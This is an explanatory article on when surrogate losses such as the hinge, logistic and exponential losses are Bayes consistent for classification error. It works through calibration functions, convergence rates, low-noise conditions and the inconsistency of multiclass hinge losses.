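# Bayes consistency and whether a surrogate loss shares its target's objective

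## What is a surrogate loss, and what would it mean for it to share the target's objective?

In machine learning, a loss function measures how bad each prediction is, and a learning algorithm searches for a model with low average loss. The algorithm often minimises a different loss from the one people care about. Someone building a spam filter wants few misfiled messages, but the training program usually minimises a smoother quantity, such as the logistic loss, which also depends on how strongly the filter leans towards each answer. The loss people want to be small is the target loss, and the one the algorithm minimises in its place is the surrogate loss. According to Zhong's doctoral thesis, *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025), surrogates are usually used because the target is computationally hard to optimise or lacks properties, such as smoothness, that optimisation algorithms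 need.

Since the early 2000s, statisticians have worked out when it is safe to replace the target with a surrogate. Their central concept is Bayes consistency. A surrogate is Bayes consistent if driving it to its lowest possible value also drives the target to its lowest possible value, for every distribution of the data. The most common surrogates for classification are Bayes consistent. Many writers go further and treat the target as the real purpose of training and the surrogate as only a means to it. Whether the mathematics supports that view is a separate question, and we need to define some terms before answering it.

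### Scores, margins and risk

The standard setting is binary classification, where an input x, such as a message, comes with a label y of +1 or −1. The learner picks a function f that gives each input a real-valued score f(x), and a decision rule turns the score into a prediction, usually by taking its sign. The product of label and score, m = y·f(x), is the margin. It is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong, and its absolute value is the score's distance from zero. If spam has the label +1, a spam message with a score of 2 has a margin of 2, and a legitimate message with the same score has a margin of −2.

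The target is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) counts a score of exactly zero as an error for both labels, so a function that scores everything 0 has an error rate of 1. Under this convention, the 0-1 loss is 1 when m ≤ 0 and 0 when m > 0.

The risk R(f) is the expected value of the loss over the data distribution. For the 0-1 loss, this is the probability that f mislabels a fresh example. Some errors are unavoidable because the same input can occur with either label. Let η(x) (eta) be the probability that the label is +1 at input x. If η(x) = 0.7, predicting +1 at x is wrong 30% of the time and predicting −1 is wrong 70% of the time, so the lowest achievable error at x is the smaller of η(x) and 1 − η(x). Averaging this over all inputs gives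 the Bayes risk R*, as Frank (2025) sets out in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*. The Bayes risk is the lowest risk that any measurable function can reach ("measurable" excludes only pathological functions). If half of all inputs have η = 0.7 and the other half have η = 0.05, the Bayes risk is half of 0.30 plus half of 0.05, or 0.175. A classifier with a risk of 0.2 then has an excess risk of 0.2 − 0.175 = 0.025.

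The same definitions work for any other function φ of the margin. The surrogate risk Rφ(f) is the expected value of φ(y·f(x)), and Rφ* is its lowest value over all measurable functions.

### Why learners rarely minimise the 0-1 loss directly

The 0-1 loss, plotted against the margin, is a step function that drops from 1 to 0. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a model, repeatedly shifts the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. But a tiny change to the weights of a linear classifier almost never changes which side of the decision boundary an example is on, so the number of errors stays the same. As He and Little (2023) note in *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem*, the gradients are zero everywhere they exist, so gradient descent has no direction to move in.

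Minimizing classification error is hard even for methods that don't use gradients. Finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors on a given dataset is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds* (2017) credits this result to Johnson and Preparata in 1978. In the worst case, it is also hard to find a classifier that is merely close to the best. Suppose examples are described by yes-or-no features, and a rule as simple as "features 3 and 8 are both present" labels 99% of them correctly. That rule is itself a linear classifier. In *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard*, Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2010) proved that it is still NP-hard to find a linear classifier that is right on 51% of the examples, even though always giving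 the more common label already achieves at least 50%.

These are worst-case results. If some linear classifier separates the data perfectly, many algorithms find one efficiently. The NP-hardness proofs also cover only algorithms that must return a linear classifier. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) points out that for algorithms free to return any kind of classifier, the evidence for hardness rests on other assumptions, including cryptographic ones. Exact minimisation is also possible on small problems. The number of steps in He and Little's algorithm grows as N^(D+1) for N examples with D features. With 150 examples and three features, they put its worst case at 1.2 seconds, but with twenty features the formula gives about 10^45 steps.

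One could instead try to smooth the step itself. In *Differentiable Zero-One Loss via Hypersimplex Projections*, Gomez, Wang and Tang (2026) do this by mapping a batch of scores to values between 0 and 1 that sum to the expected number of positive examples, then applying a squared loss. A temperature setting controls the smoothness. At low temperatures the output approaches a hard yes-or-no assignment and the useful gradients vanish, while higher temperatures restore the gradients but loosen the approximation. The result is another surrogate, though one closer in shape to the target. They report that it generalises better than standard losses when training uses large batches.

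*Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006), a central paper on consistency, notes that a well-behaved surrogate also restrains overfitting, or has a regularising effect. Some classes of functions are so rich that minimising training errors gives no guarantee on new data. For some of these classes, theorists can still bound the error of the function that minimises the surrogate on the same sample. So even a learner with unlimited computing power could have a reason to prefer the surrogate.

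### Four common surrogates

Four losses recur throughout the literature, each tied to a well-known method. The table gives natural-logarithm values for the logistic loss.

| Loss | Formula | Method | m = −1 | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 (target) | 1 if m ≤ 0, else 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | support vector machine | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−m)) | logistic regression | 1.313 | 0.693 | 0.313 | 0.049 |
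| Exponential | e^(−m) | AdaBoost | 2.718 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.050 |
| Squared | (1 − m)² | least squares | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Most textbooks write two of these losses differently. The squared loss usually appears as (y − f(x))², which equals (1 − m)² because y² = 1. The logistic loss is usually split into two cases. The machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives −log σ(f(x)) for a positive label and −log(1 − σ(f(x))) for a negative one, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a score into a probability. Since 1 − σ(z) = σ(−z), both cases reduce to log(1 + e^(−m)). *The Sign Estimator* (2025) notes that the logistic loss is also used by the standard estimator in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tunes a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers.

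All four are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on the curve never passes below it. If the score is linear in the model's parameters, the average loss is also convex in those parameters, so every local minimum is global and efficient algorithms can find one. A neural network's score is not linear in its parameters, so this benefit is lost, but the gradients are still usable.

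All of these losses are larger at a margin of −1 than at a margin of 1, but they differ in how they treat other margins. The 0-1 loss is the same at margins of 1 and 3. So is the hinge loss, whose gradient is zero for every margin above 1, so examples with such margins don't affect the gradient. The logistic and exponential losses keep falling as the margin grows and never reach zero, even on examples the model already classifies correctly. For large negative margins, the exponential loss grows fastest. At m = −3 it is about 20, compared with 4 for the hinge loss. Unlike the others, the squared loss increases as the margin rises above 1, so a correct prediction with margin 3 has a loss of 4, the same as a wrong prediction with margin −1.

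Most of these curves lie on or above the 0-1 loss everywhere. The natural-log logistic loss falls below it at m = 0, so some writers, as in *From Dependence to Causation* (2016), use base-2 logarithms, which raise the value there to exactly 1. When a surrogate is an upper bound, the error rate on the training set cannot exceed the average surrogate loss, as *Supervised Classification* (2017) explains. For example, an average hinge loss of 0.2 means at most 20% of training examples are misclassified. This bound can be very loose. A classifier that gets every example right with a margin of 0.1 has an average hinge loss of 0.9, which rules out only error rates above 90%. The bound also doesn't show whether the function that minimises the surrogate comes close to the lowest achievable error, which has to be established by a different kind of argument.

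### Three sources of error

A trained classifier can fall short of the Bayes risk for several reasons. Call the set of functions the learner can choose from the hypothesis class, H, and write R*(H) for the lowest risk in it. The excess risk then splits into two parts:

R(f) − R* = [R(f) − R*(H)] + [R*(H) − R*]

Suppose the Bayes risk is 10%, the best linear classifier has a risk of 14%, and the trained one has a risk of 17%. Four of the seven points of excess risk come from the limits of linear classifiers, so no training method confined to that class could eliminate them. The other three come from some combination of training on a finite sample instead of the whole distribution and minimising a surrogate instead of the 0-1 loss.

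Bartlett and colleagues list three sources of error: the finite sample, the limited class of functions, and the use of a surrogate. To study the surrogate alone, they remove the other two by assumption. They replace sample averages with expectations over the true distribution and let f range over all measurable functions, so any remaining shortfall is due to the surrogate.

Bayes consistency is the condition that no such shortfall remains in the limit. Formally, φ is Bayes consistent for the 0-1 loss if, for every data distribution and every sequence of functions f₁, f₂, …, R(fₖ) approaches R* whenever Rφ(fₖ) approaches Rφ*. The definition uses sequences because a minimum may not exist. As Frank observes, if every label is +1, the exponential loss falls towards zero as the score grows, but no finite score makes it zero. A test at each single input, known as calibration, decides whether φ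 meets the condition.

### From consistency to a claim about the objective

Writers on machine learning routinely describe the target as the goal and the surrogate as a means to it. In *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, people minimise the hinge loss in the hope that the 0-1 loss will fall too. The textbook chapter *Optimization for Training Deep Models* says that pure optimisation treats minimising the cost function as the goal in itself, whereas in machine learning people reduce the cost in the hope of improving some other measure of performance. Consistency theorems seem to turn this hope into a guarantee. *Statistical Learning Theory for Distributional Classification* (2026) asks in which sense a surrogate loss "maintain[s] the original task", and offers calibration as the answer. *Beyond Surrogates* (Pu, Lian and Chen, 2026), which compares evaluation metrics with one another, uses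 stronger wording and says that two metrics "share identical theoretical goals" when exactly the same predictors are optimal for both.

Put as an explicit argument, the inference runs:

1. The surrogate loss is what the training algorithm computes and reduces.
2. The surrogate is Bayes consistent, so minimising it also minimises the target.
3. Therefore the target is the real objective of training, and the surrogate is only the means of reaching it.

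The conclusion that a surrogate loss has "the same objective" as its target could mean several things. It could mean that people chose the surrogate in order to make the target small. It could mean that the two losses have the same optima, so that whatever minimises the surrogate also minimises the target. A stricter reading requires the losses to rank all candidate models alike, including the mediocre ones, so that every reduction in the surrogate is an improvement on the target. Or it could mean that swapping one loss for the other in training would leave the course of learning and the resulting model unchanged.

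## What does Bayes consistency guarantee, and why does the proof work?

Bayes consistency bears most directly on the claim that whatever minimises the surrogate also minimises the target. The standard proof, from Bartlett and colleagues, reduces a claim about whole functions to a question about single inputs. It also gives a formula that converts any level of excess surrogate risk into an upper bound on the excess error rate.

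Zhang (2004) had already proved a similar inequality for convex losses that meet some extra conditions. Lugosi and Vayatis (2004) and Steinwart (2005) had proved that the error converges for other families of losses, but without giving a rate. Bartlett and colleagues' result covers every nonnegative function of the margin. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses*, credit Steinwart (2007) with general tools that also work for more than two classes.

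### One input at a time

Take an input whose label is +1 with probability η, and give it a score s. The margin is s when the label is +1 and −s when it is −1, so the expected surrogate loss at this input is

C(s) = η·φ(s) + (1 − η)·φ(−s)

This is the conditional surrogate risk. H(η) is its lowest value over all scores (a number, unrelated to the hypothesis class H). H⁻(η) is its lowest value over scores with the wrong sign, meaning s ≤ 0 when η is above ½ and s ≥ 0 when η is below ½.

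With the exponential loss and η = 0.7, for example, C(s) = 0.7e^(−s) + 0.3e^s. C is smallest at s ≈ 0.42, where it is about 0.917. Among scores at or below zero, the best is zero, where C = 1. A wrong prediction therefore puts C at least 0.083 above its minimum. With the hinge loss, C(s) = 1 − 0.4s for scores between −1 and 1, so the minimum is 0.6, at s = 1. The best wrong score is again zero, where C = 1, so the gap is 0.4.

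A surrogate is calibrated if this gap exists, meaning H⁻(η) > H(η), for every η other than ½. The definition excludes η = ½ because both predictions are equally good there. In machine learning, "calibrated" also has an unrelated meaning: it describes forecasts whose stated probabilities match observed frequencies.

Some losses have no minimising score, so the definition can't just require that score to have the right sign. One example in Bartlett and colleagues is the sigmoid loss, 1 − tanh(m), which falls from 2 to 0 in an S-shaped curve as the margin grows. At η = 0.7 its conditional risk is 1 − 0.4·tanh(s), which falls towards 0.6 as s increases without reaching it. The gap is still 0.4, so the loss is calibrated even though it isn't convex. The strict inequality also excludes losses for which wrong scores are never optimal but come arbitrarily close to the optimum.

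### From one input to a bound on the error rate

A wrong prediction at η = 0.7 raises the chance of an error from 0.3 to 0.7, an increase of 0.4. In general the increase is θ = |2η − 1|. The smallest surrogate cost of a mistake of size θ is the gap at the matching η:

ψ̃(θ) = H⁻((1 + θ)/2) − H((1 + θ)/2)

The calibration function ψ is the largest convex function that nowhere exceeds ψ̃. For a convex calibrated loss, ψ̃ is already convex and the two coincide. The theorem is that, for every measurable function f and every distribution,

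ψ(R(f) − R*) ≤ Rφ(f) − Rφ*

The left side is ψ applied to the excess error, and the right side is the excess surrogate risk. In the proof below, f is "wrong" at an input if it predicts the less likely label there.

1. Write the excess error as an average. Where f predicts the likelier label it adds nothing to the excess, and where it is wrong it adds |2η(x) − 1|. Let Z be this quantity for a random input. Then R(f) − R* is the expected value of Z.
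2. Apply Jensen's inequality, which holds that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. It gives ψ(E[Z]) ≤ E[ψ(Z)]. This is the step that needs ψ to be convex. Because ψ(0) = 0, only the inputs where f is wrong contribute to the right side.
3. Replace ψ with ψ̃, which is at least as large. At an input where f is wrong, ψ̃(|2η(x) − 1|) equals H⁻(η(x)) − H(η(x)), the calibration gap.
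4. Compare the gap with the actual score. Where f is wrong, f(x) is one of the wrong-sign scores, and H⁻ is the minimum over those, so C(f(x)) ≥ H⁻(η(x)). The gap is therefore at most C(f(x)) − H(η(x)). Where f is right, this last difference is still zero or more, so including those inputs can only raise the average.
5. Take the average over all inputs. C(f(x)) averages to Rφ(f), and H(η(x)) averages to Rφ*, which completes the inequality.

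Step 5 assumes that f may be any measurable function. A single function can then have the best possible score at every input, so the average of H(η(x)) equals the lowest achievable surrogate risk. In a restricted class, the best score at one input may rule out the best score at another.

The earlier example had half its inputs at η = 0.7 and half at η = 0.05. A classifier that always predicts −1 is wrong on the first half, so its excess error is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Under the exponential loss, its excess surrogate risk must be at least 0.5 × 0.083, or about 0.042. The theorem guarantees only ψ(0.2), or about 0.020. The difference comes from Jensen's inequality. If every input instead had η = 0.6 and the classifier were wrong on all of them, the excess error would again be 0.2, but the excess surrogate risk could be as low as 0.020. The worst case for the bound is therefore a classifier that is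 wrong on many inputs with η close to 0.5.

No bound of this kind can be tighter. Bartlett and colleagues proved that for any θ there is a distribution on which some function has excess error exactly θ and excess surrogate risk as close to ψ(θ) as one likes.

### Calibration and consistency are the same condition

Calibration implies consistency because a calibrated loss has ψ(θ) positive for every θ above zero. If the excess error stayed above 0.05 forever, for example, the excess surrogate risk would stay above ψ(0.05), a fixed positive number, and could not approach zero.

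The converse can be proved using a distribution with a single input. Suppose calibration fails at, say, η = 0.6. Then some sequence of wrong-sign scores has conditional surrogate risk approaching the optimum. Let the input be labelled +1 60% of the time, and take a sequence of functions whose nth member gives it the nth score. The surrogate risk approaches its minimum, but every function predicts −1, so the excess error stays at 0.2. A loss that isn't calibrated is therefore not Bayes consistent, and the two conditions are equivalent.

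Bartlett and colleagues proved that a convex loss φ is calibrated if and only if it is differentiable at a margin of zero and φ′(0) < 0. The "if" direction follows from the slope of C at s = 0, which is (2η − 1)·φ′(0). When η is above ½, this slope is negative, so a small positive score has a lower risk than zero does. Because C is convex, every negative score has a higher risk than zero does.

All four common surrogates satisfy the condition. Their slopes at zero are −1 for the hinge and exponential losses, −½ for the logistic loss and −2 for the squared loss. The hinge loss has a kink at a margin of 1, and the squared loss rises again beyond that margin, but neither affects the result.

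A kink at zero does matter. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to e^(−2m) for margins up to zero and e^(−m) above it. It is strictly convex, it always decreases, and it never falls below the 0-1 loss. But its slope is −2 just to the left of zero and −1 just to the right. Consider an input with η = 0.6 and a score of zero:

- Raising the score slightly lowers the loss on +1 labels at a rate of 0.6 × 1 and raises the loss on −1 labels at a rate of 0.4 × 2. The net effect is an increase, at a rate of 0.2.
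- Lowering the score slightly saves 0.4 × 1 and costs 0.6 × 2, for a net increase at a rate of 0.8.

Zero is therefore the optimal score, as it is for every η from ⅓ to ⅔. The scores −0.1, −0.01, −0.001 and so on approach this optimum, but all predict the less likely label.

Multiplying any calibrated loss by a suitable constant makes it an upper bound on the 0-1 loss, so being an upper bound is necessary for calibration, up to scaling. It isn't sufficient, because the kinked loss is an upper bound but isn't calibrated. Some widely used losses for multiclass and adversarial problems also aren't calibrated, for other reasons.

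### The bound for common losses

For a convex calibrated loss, the cheapest wrong-sign score is always zero, so H⁻(η) = φ(0) and the formula simplifies to

ψ(θ) = φ(0) − H((1 + θ)/2)

To find ψ, we then need only the optimal score at each η. In the derivations below, we assume η > ½, so θ = 2η − 1.

For the hinge loss, C is a straight line between −1 and 1 and reaches its minimum at s = 1, where it equals 2(1 − η) = 1 − θ. We also have φ(0) = 1, so ψ(θ) = θ.

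The truncated quadratic loss equals (1 − m)² for margins m up to 1 and zero beyond, which is the squared loss without its rising part. Setting the derivative of C to zero gives an optimal score of 2η − 1, where C is 4η(1 − η) = 1 − θ², so ψ(θ) = θ². The ordinary squared loss has the same ψ because its optimal score always lies between −1 and 1, where the two losses are equal.

For the exponential loss, the optimal score is half the log-odds, ½·ln(η/(1 − η)). The minimum is 2√(η(1 − η)) = √(1 − θ²), which gives ψ(θ) = 1 − √(1 − θ²).

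For the logistic loss, the optimal score is the full log-odds, ln(η/(1 − η)), and the minimum is the entropy of the label, −η·ln η − (1 − η)·ln(1 − η). Subtracting this from φ(0) = ln 2 gives

ψ(θ) = ½[(1 + θ)·ln(1 + θ) + (1 − θ)·ln(1 − θ)]

which is close to θ²/2 when θ is small.

| Loss | ψ(θ) | Cap on excess error if excess surrogate risk is 0.02 | Excess surrogate risk needed to cap excess error at 0.01 |
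|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | θ | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Truncated quadratic | θ² | 0.14 | 0.0001 |
| Exponential | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 0.20 | 0.00005 |
| Logistic | about θ²/2 | 0.20 | 0.00005 |

If the Bayes risk is 10%, a model within 0.02 of the optimal hinge risk has an error rate of at most 12%, but the theorem allows an error rate of nearly 30% for a model equally close to the optimal logistic risk. *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) gives a bound for the exponential and logistic losses that is easier to remember. For ordinary classification, the excess error is at most the square root of twice the excess surrogate risk.

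These figures depend partly on units. Doubling the hinge loss does not change which functions minimise it, but it doubles ψ, so an excess of 0.02 on the new scale caps the error at 0.01. Writing the logistic loss with base-2 logarithms lowers its cap from 0.20 to about 0.17. Reaching an excess of 0.02 may also take more data or computing time with one loss than with another. Changing units cannot alter the shape of ψ near zero, however. Cutting the excess surrogate risk by a factor of 100 cuts the cap by a factor of 100 for the hinge loss but only about 10 for the others.

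### Why smooth losses usually have square-root rates

The difference comes from the curvature of the loss at zero. Take an input that is nearly a coin flip, with η = ½ + θ/2 and θ small. Near a score of zero, a smooth loss has the approximation

C(s) ≈ φ(0) + θ·φ′(0)·s + ½·φ″(0)·s²

The linear term rewards moving the score in the right direction, but only in proportion to θ. The quadratic term penalises any move away from zero. The best compromise is s = −θ·φ′(0)/φ″(0), a score proportional to θ, and it improves on a score of zero by

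θ²·φ′(0)² / (2φ″(0))

This is ψ(θ) for small θ. It gives θ² for the truncated quadratic and θ²/2 for the exponential and logistic losses, which agrees with the exact formulas. The hinge loss has no curvature at zero, so its optimal score jumps to 1 as soon as η exceeds ½, and the improvement is θ.

Mao and colleagues made this argument rigorous and general. If a convex loss is twice continuously differentiable, with a negative slope and positive curvature at a margin of zero, then ψ(θ) lies between two constant multiples of θ² for all small θ. The tightest bound on the error is therefore proportional to the square root of the excess surrogate risk. They call this rate universal because nearly all the smooth losses in common use meet these conditions. They also proved the same rate for the main families of multiclass losses, including the cross-entropy loss used to train most neural networks.

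Polyhedral losses are convex losses built from finitely many flat pieces, like the hinge loss. Frongillo and Waggoner (2021), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Polyhedral Losses*, proved that every consistent polyhedral surrogate has a linear bound, for any target with a finite set of possible predictions. Their proof starts from the fact that, for any calibrated loss and any fixed η, the excess error is at most some constant times the excess surrogate risk. For the exponential loss this constant is θ/ψ(θ), or about 2/θ, which grows without limit as η approaches ½, so no single constant works for every η. With a polyhedral loss, the possible label probabilities divide into finitely many regions, each with its own optimal scores. Constants are therefore needed for only a finite set of label probabilities, and the largest of them works for all label probabilities.

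A linear bound doesn't by itself make the hinge loss the better choice. Frongillo and Waggoner point out that with n training examples, the excess surrogate risk of a polyhedral loss such as the hinge typically falls in proportion to 1/√n, whereas that of a smooth loss can fall in proportion to 1/n. Ignoring constants, 10,000 examples would reduce the hinge loss's excess surrogate risk to 0.01, and the linear bound then limits the excess error to 0.01. The same number of examples would reduce the smooth loss's excess surrogate risk to 0.0001, but its bound on the excess error is the square root of that, which is also 0.01. Mahdavi and colleagues had found the same trade-off between faster learning and a weaker bound in a family of smoothed hinge losses.

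### Low noise

The square-root rate comes from distributions on which a classifier can be wrong at many inputs where η(X) is close to ½. The guarantee improves when such inputs are rare. Mammen and Tsybakov (1999) formalised this condition by requiring that the probability that η(X) lies within ε of ½, without equalling it, is at most a constant times ε^β. A larger β means fewer of these ambiguous inputs.

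Bartlett and colleagues use an equivalent condition with a noise exponent a = β/(1 + β), which runs from 0 to 1. It requires that the share of inputs on which f predicts the less likely label is at most c·(R(f) − R*)^a, for some constant c and every f. When a = 0, every distribution satisfies the condition. *Large margin classifiers*, a shorter version of the same work, notes that the condition holds with a = 1 exactly when |2η(X) − 1| never falls below some positive constant, so that no input is close to ambiguous.

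For a loss whose ψ behaves like θ², the excess error is then at most a constant times the excess surrogate risk raised to the power 1/(2 − a). The power is ½ with no restriction on noise, ⅔ at a = ½, and 1 at a = 1. The proof divides the inputs by how ambiguous they are. Highly ambiguous inputs contribute little excess error because mistakes on them are rare and each adds little. On all other inputs, a mistake raises the surrogate risk by at least a fixed proportion of the excess error it causes.

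Suppose that every input has η at or below 0.3 or at or above 0.7. With the exponential loss, each mistake then adds at least 0.083 to the surrogate risk for every 0.4 it adds to the error, so the excess error is at most about 4.8 times the excess surrogate risk. If the excess surrogate risk is 0.02, the excess error is at most about 0.10, compared with 0.20 under the general bound. If it is 0.0002, the limit is about 0.001, compared with 0.02. The tighter bound holds for the same loss and algorithm, so nobody needs to know in advance that the noise is low.

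Smooth and polyhedral losses also no longer have equally good guarantees when noise is low. Bartlett and colleagues showed that with a strictly convex loss and a suitable convex class of functions, the surrogate risk can converge to the best in the class faster than 1/√n. When a = 1, the conversion from surrogate risk to error rate is linear, so the error rate converges just as fast. The hinge loss's conversion is already linear, so low noise doesn't improve it. Which loss has the better guarantee therefore depends on the distribution, although consistency does not.

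### Smooth losses with linear rates

For some time, researchers suspected that a smooth convex loss could not have a linear surrogate regret bound. *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses* (Cao, Bao and colleagues, 2025) lists several papers that had implied this.

The curvature argument also allows rates other than square-root and linear, because the rate depends on the loss's curvature at zero. For simulations in their 2006 paper, Bartlett and colleagues used a family of convex losses equal to a constant minus 2m plus |m|^p, with p above 1. For these, ψ(θ) is proportional to θ^(p/(p − 1)). At p = 2 this is the familiar θ². At p = 3.5 the loss is smooth but has no curvature at zero, and ψ is proportional to θ^1.4, so the rate lies between square-root and linear. At p = 1.5 the curvature at zero is infinite and the rate is a cube root, worse than that of any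 loss in the table.

Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, take this to its limit with losses that are exactly linear for margins between −1 and 1 and curved on either side. The version built from the exponential loss is 2 − m in the middle, e^(1 − m) for margins above 1, and 2 + e^(−1 − m) for margins below −1. The slopes match at both joins, so the loss has no kink. At an input with η = ½ + θ/2, a score of 1 gives a conditional risk of 2 − θ, compared with 2 for a score of zero. Therefore ψ(θ) is at least θ, and the guarantee is at least as strong as that of the hinge loss.

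The full calculation for this version is short. When η is above ½, the optimal score is 1 + ½·ln(η/(1 − η)), which is the optimal score for the exponential loss shifted up by 1. Substituting it gives

ψ(θ) = θ + 1 − √(1 − θ²)

the sum of the hinge and exponential values. The linear core contributes the linear term. The tails make the optimal score reveal η, whereas the optimal hinge score is 1 or −1 and reveals only which label is likelier.

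Mohri and Zhong show that if the core runs from −τ to τ, the excess error is at most the excess surrogate risk divided by τ, so a narrower core gives a weaker guarantee. They checked the rates by exact calculation on single inputs, with η exceeding ½ by 0.0001 to 0.1. For cores with τ from 0.1 to 5, the excess error was proportional to the excess surrogate risk, while for the logistic loss it was proportional to the square root of that risk. As they shrank τ towards 0.00001, the results came to match those of the logistic loss.

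Cao and colleagues had already found a more general construction, which works for any target with finitely many possible predictions. It starts from a smooth convex function of the label probabilities, such as negative entropy, and subtracts the lowest target risk achievable at those probabilities. A standard recipe turns the result into a convex smooth surrogate. The excess surrogate risk then splits into a nonnegative term plus a weighted average of the excess target risks of the possible predictions. The decision rule picks the prediction with the largest weight. With N predictions, that weight is at least 1/N, so the excess target risk is at most N times the excess surrogate risk. They also show how to replace N with a smaller number when the target has a simple structure. In addition, they prove that the label probabilities can still be recovered, which other researchers had conjectured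 was impossible with a linear bound. According to Mohri and Zhong, the binary version of this loss belongs to their Linear-Core family. With more classes the two differ, since the general construction requires solving a small optimisation problem at each training step, while the Linear-Core losses have explicit formulas.

These results correct the explanation of the square-root rate, but they don't improve the guarantee for the logistic or exponential loss, both of which have positive curvature at zero. They also don't settle which loss needs the least data. Bartlett and colleagues' argument for learning faster than 1/√n requires a strictly convex loss, and a loss with a linear core is not strictly convex.

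### The exact scope of the guarantee

Bayes consistency is a claim about any distribution and any sequence of measurable functions whose surrogate risk approaches its minimum.

Because consistency must hold for any distribution, it is a property of the loss alone, and someone choosing a loss doesn't need to know anything about the data. A loss is inconsistent if it fails on a single distribution, even one that has only one input and resembles no real dataset. The bound is also set by the worst case, so on most distributions the error will be well below it.

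"Measurable functions" means that the surrogate risk has to approach the lowest value any function could reach. If the best function in a learner's class has a logistic risk 0.02 above that value, the learner's excess logistic risk can never fall below 0.02. The learner then can't meet the definition's condition, and the cap on its excess error stays at about 0.20 however much data it has.

The guarantee also concerns the limit of full minimisation, and reducing the surrogate risk on the way there need not reduce the error. Take a single input with η = 0.7 and the exponential loss. A score of 2 predicts the more likely label and is wrong 30% of the time, but its surrogate risk is about 2.31 because the score is far too high for such an uncertain label. A score of −0.01 is wrong 70% of the time, but its surrogate risk is only about 1.00. Moving from the first score to the second therefore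 cuts the surrogate risk by more than half while more than doubling the error rate. The lowest possible surrogate risk at this input is 0.917, and a score is guaranteed to be positive only if its surrogate risk is within 0.083 of that minimum.

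## Which surrogates fail the test, and what do they minimise instead?

For two classes, the hinge, logistic, exponential and squared losses are all Bayes consistent. With three or more classes, or with a target other than the plain error rate, many widely used convex surrogates are inconsistent. In all these settings, consistency requires that, at every input, scores that lead to a suboptimal prediction keep the expected surrogate loss strictly above its minimum.

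### Multiclass hinge losses

With n classes, the learner gives each input a list of scores, u₁ to uₙ, and the usual decision rule picks the class with the highest score. In 2001, Crammer and Singer extended the support vector machine to this setting by comparing the score of the true class y with the best of the other scores:

L(u, y) = max(0, 1 + (highest score among the other classes) − u_y)

The loss is zero when the true class leads by at least 1.

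Take an input that belongs to class 1 with probability 0.4 and to classes 2 and 3 with probability 0.3 each. If all three scores are equal, the loss is 1 whatever the label, so the expected loss is 1. Now raise the score of class 1 by t, where t is at most 1. The loss falls to 1 − t if the label is class 1 and rises to 1 + t otherwise, so the expected loss is

0.4(1 − t) + 0.6(1 + t) = 1 + 0.2t

Moving towards the right answer makes the surrogate risk worse.

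No other scores give a lower expected loss. Suppose class k has the highest score and leads the next class by g. The loss is at least 1 − g if the label is k and at least 1 + g if it isn't, so the expected loss is at least 1 + (1 − 2p_k)g, where p_k is the probability of class k. If every class has a probability below ½, this bound exceeds 1 for any positive lead. Equal scores are therefore optimal both for probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and for 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, so no decision rule based on the scores alone can pick the most probable class in both cases.

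The drop in accuracy can be large. Suppose one class has probability 0.49 and ten others have probability 0.051 each. Equal scores still minimise the surrogate risk, so a classifier can come arbitrarily close to the minimum while scoring one of the ten rare classes slightly above the rest. It is then wrong 94.9% of the time, when the lowest achievable error rate is 51%.

If class k has a probability above ½, the factor 1 − 2p_k is negative, so the expected loss falls as the lead grows, up to a lead of 1. The optimal scores then do identify the most likely class. *Consistent Algorithms for Multiclass Classification with a Reject Option* (Ramaswamy, Tewari and Agarwal, 2015) credits a 2004 paper by Zhang on multiclass methods with the result that the Crammer-Singer loss is consistent for the error rate on any distribution where every input has a class with probability above ½. Realizable data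 always meet this condition because each input has only one possible label.

Weston and Watkins had proposed a different extension in the late 1990s. Their loss sums the hinge penalties max(0, 1 − (u_y − u_i)) over every competing class i, whereas Crammer and Singer keep only the largest. It gets the first example right, since scores of 1, 0 and 0 have an expected loss of 1.8, compared with 2 for equal scores. But when the probabilities are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, the best scores are 1, 1 and 0, with an expected loss of 1.45, compared with 1.65 for scores of 1, 0 and 0. The top two classes tie, and would still tie if their probabilities were swapped, so the scores don't show which class is more probable.

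Tewari and Bartlett (2007), in *On the Consistency of Multiclass Classification Methods*, used a general geometric test to prove that both losses are inconsistent. They also asked whether replacing the hinge with a different binary loss φ would make them consistent. The table gives their results for four ways of building a multiclass loss from φ. The third comes from Lee, Lin and Wahba.

| Loss when the true class is y | Hinge | Truncated quadratic | Exponential |
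|---|---|---|---|
| Crammer-Singer: the largest φ(u_y − u_i) over other classes i | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| Weston-Watkins: the sum of φ(u_y − u_i) over other classes i | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Lee-Lin-Wahba: the sum of φ(−u_i) over other classes i, with scores that sum to zero | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| φ(u_y) alone, with scores that sum to zero | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |

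A smooth φ makes the Weston-Watkins loss consistent, but not the Crammer-Singer loss. Suppose three classes have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and equal scores. Raising the most probable class's score slightly then increases the expected Crammer-Singer loss at a rate of −0.2·φ′(0), which is positive for any φ that slopes downwards at zero. The loss has a kink because it takes the maximum over competing classes, and smoothing φ doesn't remove it.

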